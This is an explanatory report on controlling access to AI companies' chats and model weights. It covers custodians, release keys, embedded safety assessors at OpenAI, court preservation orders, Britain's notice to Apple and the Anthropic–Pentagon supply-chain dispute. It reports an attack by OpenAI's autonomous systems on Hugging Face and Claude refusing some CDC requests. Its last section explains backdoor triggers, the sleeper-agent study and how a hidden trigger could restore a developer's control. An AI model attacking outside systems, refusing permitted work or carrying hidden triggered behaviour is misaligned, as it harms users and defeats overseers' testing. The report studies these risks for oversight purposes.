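The custodian can instead focus on limiting the information that leaves the facility, for example by allowing only short reports in a fixed format, which slows any leak. This works better for an archive that reviewers seldom open than for a chatbot, which must send long, unpredictable answers to millions of people.

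### The ownership change of 2026

A 2024 law required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the US market. In January 2026, a new joint venture took over responsibility for American users' data, the recommendation algorithm and content moderation. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each own 15% of the venture, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. The venture planned to retrain the algorithm on American users' data. Oracle still hosts that data and checks the software.

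The change ended ByteDance's majority control, which Oracle's custody of the data had left in place. But Oracle now owns part of the business whose data it guards. It has good reason to keep ByteDance out, but less reason to object if the joint venture wants to use the data in ways that users would dislike.

### What a custodian needs

T-Systems could keep a Microsoft engineer out because the engineer could not open the system without its help. A hosting company that supplies only bare machines controls only access to the building. A custodian therefore first needs sole control of a key required to read the data. It also needs engineers who can recognise a bad request, and enough of them to answer good requests promptly.

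Paying the custodian without giving the developer leverage over it is harder to arrange. Suppose a developer pays a custodian $10 million a year under a contract with five years left, and threatens to cancel it unless the custodian grants an improper request. Refusing would cost the custodian $50 million. If giving in has a one in ten chance of being discovered, refusing makes financial sense only if exposure would cost the custodian more than $500 million. Most of this pressure would go away if the developer couldn't cancel the contract early, or if the custodian were paid from a fund that all developers contributed to and someone else managed.

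Customers or a regulator would also need the right to sue the custodian for a breach, and a way to learn of it. If only the developer can sue, nobody will, because the developer is the one who asked for the access.

Finally, the custodian needs a right to refuse the developer's requests, and the developer shouldn't be able to get around a refusal by hiring a more compliant custodian. The contract could require several months' notice to customers before any change of custodian, giving them time to delete their data or leave.

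### A release key for model weights

A custodian of weights doesn't have to store them. It could instead hold part of the key that unlocks them, in a key service like the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. One version would work like this:

1. Sealed hardware creates the key to the encrypted weights and splits it in two. The developer gets one part and the custodian the other.
2. To start the model, a server sends the custodian an attestation of its software and the developer's reason for the request.
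3. The custodian checks both against the agreed rules and sends its part of the key, encrypted so that only that server can read it.
4. The server combines the two parts in protected memory and loads the model.
5. After a week, the server erases the key and the readable weights, and has to ask again.

The last step lets the custodian refuse even after the model is running, and a refusal takes effect within seven days. The scheme assumes that the developer has no other readable copy of the weights and can't defeat the sealed hardware in its own building.

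*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar controls for governments to use. It calls for hardware that could stop dangerous training runs, and its list of mechanisms includes "model locking" and "offline licensing". Under the usual proposal for offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence signed by an outside authority. The main aim is to prevent companies from training a dangerous model, whereas a release key controls a model that already exists. The paper concedes that some of its mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that require changes to hardware.

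### Who could hold the key

| Candidate | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Already runs key services, with engineers on duty at all hours | Earns much more from selling the developer computing power; may also own shares in it or have the machines |
| Audit firm | Used to confidential work and to documenting its decisions | Usually chosen and paid by its client; seldom runs live systems |
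| Public body | Can have its own budget and a legal duty to refuse | May be the party that users fear; may lack engineers |

Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so the companies with the most suitable skills are among the least independent. A public body would be more independent but less skilled. OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate advanced models, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026). Checking a request against written rules is easier than evaluating a model, but an agency would still need engineers who could examine new server software every few weeks.

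Several custodians could share the job, so that a developer would have to persuade more than one kind of institution. Sharing can also reduce delays. If a single custodian is reachable 99% of the time, the developer can't start the model on new servers for about 88 hours a year. If the developer needs both of two such custodians, that becomes about 174 hours. But if any three of five are enough, and their failures are independent, it is about five minutes. These figures cover only technical failures, and three people who must each consider an unusual request will take longer than one.

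Delay matters most in an emergency, for example when a developer has to replace a misbehaving model with an older one. The developer could have an override for such cases, as ICANN does for the internet's root key. The override should alert customers and every custodian immediately, to discourage the developer from using it routinely.

### New ways for things to go wrong

A custodian gives thieves another target, though a poor one if it holds only half of a key. The danger is much greater if it stores readable chats, particularly for several developers.

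Over time, a custodian may also come to share the developer's outlook. Its staff deal with the developer's engineers every day and never meet the users, and some of them may hope to work for the developer later. Fixed terms and a waiting period before they can take such a job would help. The custodian could also publish how many requests it had refused. Years without a refusal might mean that the developer had made only proper requests, but customers would have reason to ask whether the custodian was still independent.

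Outsiders who can read the data create a more direct risk. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action over outside reviewers, alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, according to Law360. No court has ruled on these allegations. The companies described in the suit are contractors who read chats for OpenAI, not custodians who could refuse it access. But a user who objects to strangers reading her chats is unlikely to be reassured that a custodian is reading them to protect her. A custodian should therefore approve access without reading the chats whenever it can.

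### Inspectors

An inspector holds no keys and can't block access, but may look at what the company does and report on it. This avoids the delays of going through a custodian and adds less for an attacker to steal. But inspectors depend on the company for access to what they inspect.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his promise to the alarm over an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

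On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations that would work inside it.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and a planned test of its monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
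| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. OpenAI must approve each person who takes part. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI may also request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can still report which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. It accepts computing power, equipment and desks, but no other compensation.

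If the two sides disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also get the complete report, so if OpenAI's managers removed something embarrassing, some people above them would know.

Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned a debugging tool that bypassed the access log, Apollo would have to find the tool independently or ask OpenAI to confirm it existed. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal.

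### The dispute over access

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, they must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a complaint about management will probably stay silent under that rule.

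OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" and said the company wanted to abandon it quietly. Korbak had a grievance, but he knew the work well because he had been the technical contact for two outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack.

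By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training". Faisal reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and regretted that Meinke had spoken while discussions continued. If that access was only initial, OpenAI could still add more. But OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo's complaint, because it had promised access to selected "models and training checkpoints", in the plural, as well as monitoring systems. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

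Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since OpenAI ran them voluntarily and chose credible partners, but agrees that they don't fulfil Altman's promise. The quarrel shows one advantage of letting assessors describe their own working conditions. If Apollo had lacked that right, the public might have read its eventual report without knowing how little its staff had seen.

None of the four published assignments covers which OpenAI employees open customers' chats. An inspector checking this would need the access logs, a list of every internal tool that reaches the chats, and private conversations with the engineers who maintain those tools. The auditing organisation AVERI, launched in January 2026, takes a similar view of AI audits in general. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI defines four levels of assurance in its founding framework and argues that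 credible audits need deep, secure access to information that companies don't publish.

Inspectors may need to keep their tests secret, because a company that knows the test can prepare for it. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind staff on an evaluation in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An inspector of access logs could likewise choose which chats to trace without telling the company in advance.

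The timing of publication matters too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in principles for assessors published in September, asks for time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. That is sensible for a security hole that a thief could use, but less so for a finding that managers had read customers' chats, since customers would want to know at once.

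### Reviewers approved by Anthropic's trust

Inspectors are more independent if the managers they inspect can't choose them alone. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses. Anthropic must also brief the trust regularly. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they have less to lose from a critical review than its executives do.

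However, Anthropic still selects the candidates, so the trust could reject a reviewer who seemed too friendly but might never hear of a tougher one Anthropic passed over. OpenAI's arrangement gives the Safety and Security Committee a role in disputes, but OpenAI itself approves each Transluce assessor.

The trust's power covers risk reports, not customers' chats. It could still be useful for model weights, because those reports describe how Anthropic protects them. A reviewer who read the caveats Anthropic redacted from its August 2026 report could tell the public whether any let management copy the weights without a second person's approval.

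## Orders from courts and governments: OpenAI's preserved chats and Apple in Britain

A judge or minister can force a company to break its promises about users' data, even if the company intended to keep them. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep chats it had promised to delete, and the British government ordered Apple to maintain access to backups that Apple had designed so that even it could not read them.

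### The chats OpenAI had to keep

The New York Times and other news publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They say OpenAI trained its models on their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduces the articles for users. To prove the second claim, they wanted to see what ChatGPT had written, but OpenAI was deleting some of it. When a user deletes a chat or closes a temporary one, OpenAI's policy is to remove the chat from its systems within 30 days.

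In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to order OpenAI to keep all its chat logs. She asked whether it could set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, and if not, "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world, but didn't say whether it would set the chats aside. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), she ordered it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

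OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, and said it was "taking the steps it can to comply". Wang took this to mean that OpenAI could keep the chats, which answered her question, and she refused the request on 16 May. OpenAI said that full compliance would take months of engineering, but it had already begun to keep the text of prompts and answers. A company that deletes data on a schedule can usually comply with such an order by stopping the deletions.

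OpenAI (2025) then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, arguing that the order forced it to "jettison" its commitment to let users control their conversations. In the same filing, it called its commitments to API customers "ironclad", although the order had overridden them three weeks earlier. Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Someone had also tried to join the case to defend the privacy of people with no stake in it, but the court rejected the request on procedural grounds.

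### Who was exempt, and what happened to the data

The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use of the API, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It didn't cover the version for universities or ChatGPT Enterprise. Judge Wang excluded Enterprise at a hearing on 27 May, but could have decided otherwise. For API customers with zero data retention, OpenAI had nothing to preserve because it had never stored their prompts or answers.

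OpenAI said it kept the preserved chats in a separate, secure system, where only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could open them, and only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI enforced these restrictions itself, just as Anthropic enforces the limits on its reviewers. A user who had deleted a chat so that nobody could read it now had to rely on OpenAI to control access to it.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and the court approved this on 9 October. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended as of 26 September, about four and a half months after it began. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, add that it also had to keep preserving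 data from selected accounts, identified by their internet domains.

In October 2025 OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September. The period presumably starts in April because chats that users deleted then were still within the 30-day period before erasure when the order arrived. The company said it would not give this data to the Times, the court or anyone else "at this time".

### Twenty million conversations

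The publishers also asked for a sample of 120 million of the tens of billions of chats that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, and OpenAI negotiated this down to 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work. Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026.

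OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' admission, more than 99.99% of these chats had nothing to do with their claims about ChatGPT's output. That would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant chats out of 20 million. Wang thought the others could still matter to OpenAI's defence that it made fair use of the articles, because they might show what people use ChatGPT for. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied her on privacy: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting what the publishers may do with the chats.

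Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. These orders matter even to users who trust OpenAI completely, because the company could have kept every employee away from a chat for two years and still have had to give a copy to a newspaper's lawyers.

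Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Law in *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data. That is a little unfair, because many users want to find their old conversations. But OpenAI could store those conversations in a form that only the user can read, as Apple does with some backups.

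### Why a court might want deleted chats

The publishers had a reasonable argument for keeping deleted chats. Wang gave the example of a user who gets Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete everything. If many people did this, the remaining chats would understate how often ChatGPT reproduces articles. Suppose one chat in 10,000 reproduces an article, and users delete half of those chats but only a tenth of the rest. Only about one in 18,000 of the remaining chats would then reproduce an article.

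OpenAI replied that the publishers had no evidence that anyone was covering their tracks. Stein nevertheless called it a "permissible inference" that some users would, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). OpenAI also offered to test whether deleted chats differed from the others. Wang supported the test but kept the order in force in the meantime.

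The order was harder to justify for the API. API customers can't delete individual records, and OpenAI removes all stored logs after 30 days, so no customer could have hidden anything by deleting selected records. Wang still kept the API within the order.

A lawsuit can also test whether a company's statements are true. OpenAI had told the court that searching its chats would be burdensome. According to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*, the publishers now allege that OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million de-identified conversations and had used it to look for copyright infringement. They say one of its engineers revealed this in court-ordered testimony in April 2026. A mathematician such as Tristan Buckmaster, who can't find out whether OpenAI trained on his drafts, could learn a good deal if a court ordered the company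 to preserve its access logs and its engineers to testify under oath.

In July The New York Times (2026) and the other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding evidence, and to tell the jury that OpenAI had deleted billions of logs. OpenAI had earlier denied in a sworn declaration that it had deleted anything in response to the lawsuit. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in November.

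### Britain's notice to Apple

Apple can normally decrypt an iCloud backup if the police bring a warrant, because it has the key. With Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, the user's devices create and keep the keys, so Apple can't open the files it stores.

In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. Such a notice obliges a company to build and maintain the means of carrying out surveillance warrants, and this can include removing encryption that the company has applied. The authorities still need a warrant for the surveillance itself, as Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *How the Government Lost Control of Neither Confirm Nor Deny*. The company can ask for a review and then appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for surveillance cases, but it may not reveal the notice without the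 Home Secretary's permission.

Apple couldn't decrypt the backups it already held. But it writes the software that creates the keys, so it could regain access in either of two ways:

1. It could send out an update that made each device give Apple a copy of its key. This would open old backups as well as new ones.
2. It could withdraw the setting. New backups would then use keys that Apple held.

Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. In February 2025 it withdrew the setting in Britain and said existing users there would have a period of time to disable it themselves. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have effectively complied with the notice by withdrawing the setting, though the notice's terms remain secret.

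A court filing indicated that the first notice covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world. If so, the withdrawal can't have met it in full. American officials objected strongly to the notice, and in August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The next month Britain issued a new demand limited to British users, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*.

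The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice, something the government had refused to admit for almost two years. Keenan and Basri say no British court had previously confirmed such an order publicly against the government's wishes. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful, and the main hearing is due in the first half of 2027. People in Britain who hadn't switched the setting on before Apple withdrew it still can't use it.

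The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, parcel or car, and that the same should apply online. A spokesperson told Martin that Apple had lawfully helped to catch criminals for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Without that ability, a valid warrant for a terrorist's backup might produce only unreadable data. But unlike a search of one suspect's home, withdrawing the setting also left law-abiding people less protected against anyone who breaks into Apple's servers.

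### Old data and new designs

An order for data that already exists has different limits from an order to change how a system works.

| What the company has | Order to hand over old chats | Order to change the system |
|---|---|---|
| Readable chats, with a promise not to use them | It can comply | It can keep them longer or copy more of them |
| Encrypted chats, with the key on the user's device | It can supply only unreadable files | It can collect keys, or stop offering the encryption |
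| No stored chats | It has nothing to supply | It can start recording |

Zero data retention therefore fully protects past chats from an order, but it protects future chats less. Wang's order covered only logs that OpenAI was already creating and then deleting. Whether a government can demand more depends on the country's law, and Britain's expressly allows it to require new capabilities.

Even where such an order is lawful, a design that denies the developer access can make it harder to carry out secretly. Apple wasn't free to tell its users about the notice, but they could see that a setting had disappeared. Complying with an order to record requests to Private Cloud Compute would likewise leave an entry in Apple's public software log. OpenAI, by contrast, can stop deleting chats without visibly changing ChatGPT. Its users found out because the court case was public, and they might not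 have noticed a secret order.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build "pause" controls, which can suspend deletion for particular users, regions or products. This is good advice for a company that expects to be sued, because it could preserve ten people's chats instead of everyone's. But the company's managers could use the same controls for their own purposes, and a government could ask the company to use them. A company that wants to be unable to keep chats has to make that choice before any dispute begins, because courts can punish it for destroying evidence afterwards.

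### A custodian in another country

A foreign custodian, such as Microsoft's German trustee, can help keep data from the developer's government if only the custodian has the key and the developer has no right to demand it. A court in the developer's country can order the developer to ask for the key, but if the custodian refuses, the court may have no power over it. The authorities would need help from the custodian's country, whose courts might object. If two custodians in different countries each held part of the key, neither country could open the archive alone.

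Merely moving the servers achieves much less. API customers can choose where OpenAI's servers process their data, but the May 2025 order applied to them anyway, because OpenAI still controlled the logs. The exceptions the court approved in October depended on where a user's request came from. Britain's notice likewise reached an American company, and a custodian that does business in Britain might be in the same position as Apple.

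The custodian's own government can also give it orders, so a customer who moves her data abroad exchanges one state's power for another's, or becomes subject to both. Governments may restrain each other, as American pressure on Britain did for Apple's customers outside Britain, but that pressure didn't restore the setting for British users.

A foreign custodian also cannot protect a chat before receiving it, because a court or government with power over the developer could order the developer to save a copy of each prompt as it arrives.

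## Anthropic and the Pentagon: proving that a delivered model is out of reach

A customer that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to worry that the developer is saving its prompts as they arrive, but it may still worry that the developer has some control over the model. In 2026 Anthropic argued in two American courts that it could not access the Claude models it had supplied to the Pentagon.

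### The dispute over Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In late 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave it until 27 February 2026 to drop those too, and Anthropic refused.

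On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations barred Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them. Anthropic challenged one designation in San Francisco and the other in Washington, as the second law requires. In April the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), told both sides to explain whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them.

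### What each side said

Anthropic's evidence came mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described it in the San Francisco case, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). According to Ramasamy, Anthropic hands each model to the department or its main contractor and then cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it. Anthropic can't patch a delivered model the way it would patch ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. Cloud companies and the department test each replacement without Anthropic's supervision before approving it.

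Ramasamy also said that Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. On this account, the two disputed restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them or directly seeing whether the department obeyed them.

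Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, warned in a memo of 2 March that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He repeated the warning to the court on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They said the department feared that Anthropic would secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect the company's own moral and policy views.

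Parloff (2026) live-blogged the 30 July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow, for the government, said that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it but can't do the same with a model. He argued that the department has to trust its supplier because each update is another chance to slip in a restriction. Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, replied that this is true of every leading AI developer. He added that a real saboteur would have promised anything and then sabotaged the model, instead of taking a public stand over contract terms.

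One reason the government distrusted Anthropic was that an executive there had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Harlow said the executive was questioning whether that use was right. Lin found that the record didn't show what the concern had been, or that Anthropic had done anything to stop the operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company had no objection.

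### Three kinds of reach

A developer could have a hold over a delivered model in three ways, and a customer needs different evidence to rule out each.

| Kind of reach | Example | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Live access to the running system | Switching the model off during an operation | Network isolation and fixed fingerprints of the files |
| Control of future versions | Adding a restriction to next year's model | Customer approval of every update |
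| Behaviour put in during training | Giving wrong answers when a certain phrase appears | Tests of the model, which can't fully exclude it |

Live access is the easiest to rule out because the customer can check for it. Its engineers can confirm that the servers have no connection to the developer and that none of the developer's staff have accounts on them. The engineers should also inspect the software that came with the model, since a hidden timer could shut the model down without any signal from outside. They could, for example, set the servers' clocks forward a year and see whether the model still runs.

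To detect a swapped file, the customer can compute a fingerprint of the weights when testing ends and check it each time the model starts. The customer should also fingerprint the filters and settings around the model, because they affect its answers. If another company owns the servers, remote attestation could show which files the servers have loaded, but the customer still has to trust whoever runs them. Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms, so evidence that Anthropic had no access doesn't show that the partners had none.

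### Control of future versions

A developer can't replace a model without the customer's knowledge if the customer must approve every update. Lin concluded that worries about future Claude models were not urgent, because the Pentagon decided when to deploy them.

But approval only lets the Pentagon refuse a version it dislikes; it can't make Anthropic train a different one. If it keeps refusing, it will be left with an old model while its adversaries' models improve. The appeals court made a similar point when it wrote that the department can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from the news site Bot Mutiny.

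A customer can reduce this dependence by buying from several developers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors. A customer can also negotiate a right to keep running the version it has, which would at least give it time to switch.

### Why trained-in behaviour is hardest to exclude

Some trained-in behaviour is easy to find. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The government cited this as an example of what might happen in a war. Lin noted that the agency had used the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested malice. Testers who try a department's usual tasks will probably find refusals like these before anyone depends on the model.

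Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose testers try n prompts and nothing goes wrong. If the model fails on a fraction p of all prompts, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. After 10,000 clean tests, the testers can be fairly confident that the model fails on fewer than 0.03% of prompts. At a million prompts a day, that could still mean up to 300 failures. The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble real use, and a war may produce prompts that nobody thought to try.

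Tests are weakest against behaviour that somebody has hidden on purpose, because that person can choose a trigger the testers are unlikely to use. If the trigger is eight letters long, there are about 209 billion (26⁸) possibilities. At a million tests a day, trying them all would take about 570 years. The trigger could also be a date or a news event that comes after the tests.

In 2024 a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A customer who had tested the model only with 2023 prompts would not have found the security holes.

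A hidden trigger could give the developer back some live control. The developer could publish the trigger phrase in an article and wait for an analyst to ask the model to summarise it. The network would still be isolated, and the file's fingerprint would still match because the file had contained the behaviour from the start. Anthropic's two-person rule for access to weights would not prevent this, since the people who train a model are authorised to change it.

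The customer also can't reliably find hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights. An inspector could search the training records for suspicious examples, but would have to trust that the records were complete. Even a sincere promise from the developer isn't enough, because a model can learn behaviour that its developer didn't intend and doesn't know about. The customer could give important tasks to a second company's model and compare the answers. This would catch some sabotage, since two developers are unlikely to have hidden the same behaviour.

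There is no public evidence that Anthropic hid anything in Claude. Lin noted that the government did not claim its own audit had found sabotage, and had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model. But Harlow was right that a buyer can't fully inspect an opaque model, so the Pentagon has to place some trust in any developer it buys from.

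### The two rulings

On 27 August Lin set aside one of the designations. The law behind it is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, for example by hiding malicious functions in it. She found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning this. Many suppliers could hide something in an update, she wrote, and Anthropic stood out only because it had asked questions and publicly explained why it rejected the department's terms. She concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

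Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, had filed a brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read that law to cover the risk that anyone, even with good intentions, may manipulate a product to deny its function. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon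 supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic still shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version. On this reasoning, a developer could prove that it has no live access and still count as a risk, because its training might make the next version refuse a task. Every developer shapes its models through training, so none could avoid the label with technical evidence alone.

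Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny reports, she argued that "manipulate" should refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

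Henderson's distinction between open and hidden restrictions is useful to customers, who can read an open restriction, test for it and buy elsewhere. The majority's approach also makes some sense, because a commander needs the system to work whatever the supplier's motives. Lin herself agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers, but she objected to the much broader measures against Anthropic.

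The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Anthropic argues that the two rulings conflict, and on 13 October it asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the appeals court's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive.

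The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it acts, the designation under the 2018 law stays in force. If Anthropic wins, fewer kinds of conduct may count as a supply-chain risk, but the Pentagon will still be unable to rule out hidden behaviour in any developer's model.
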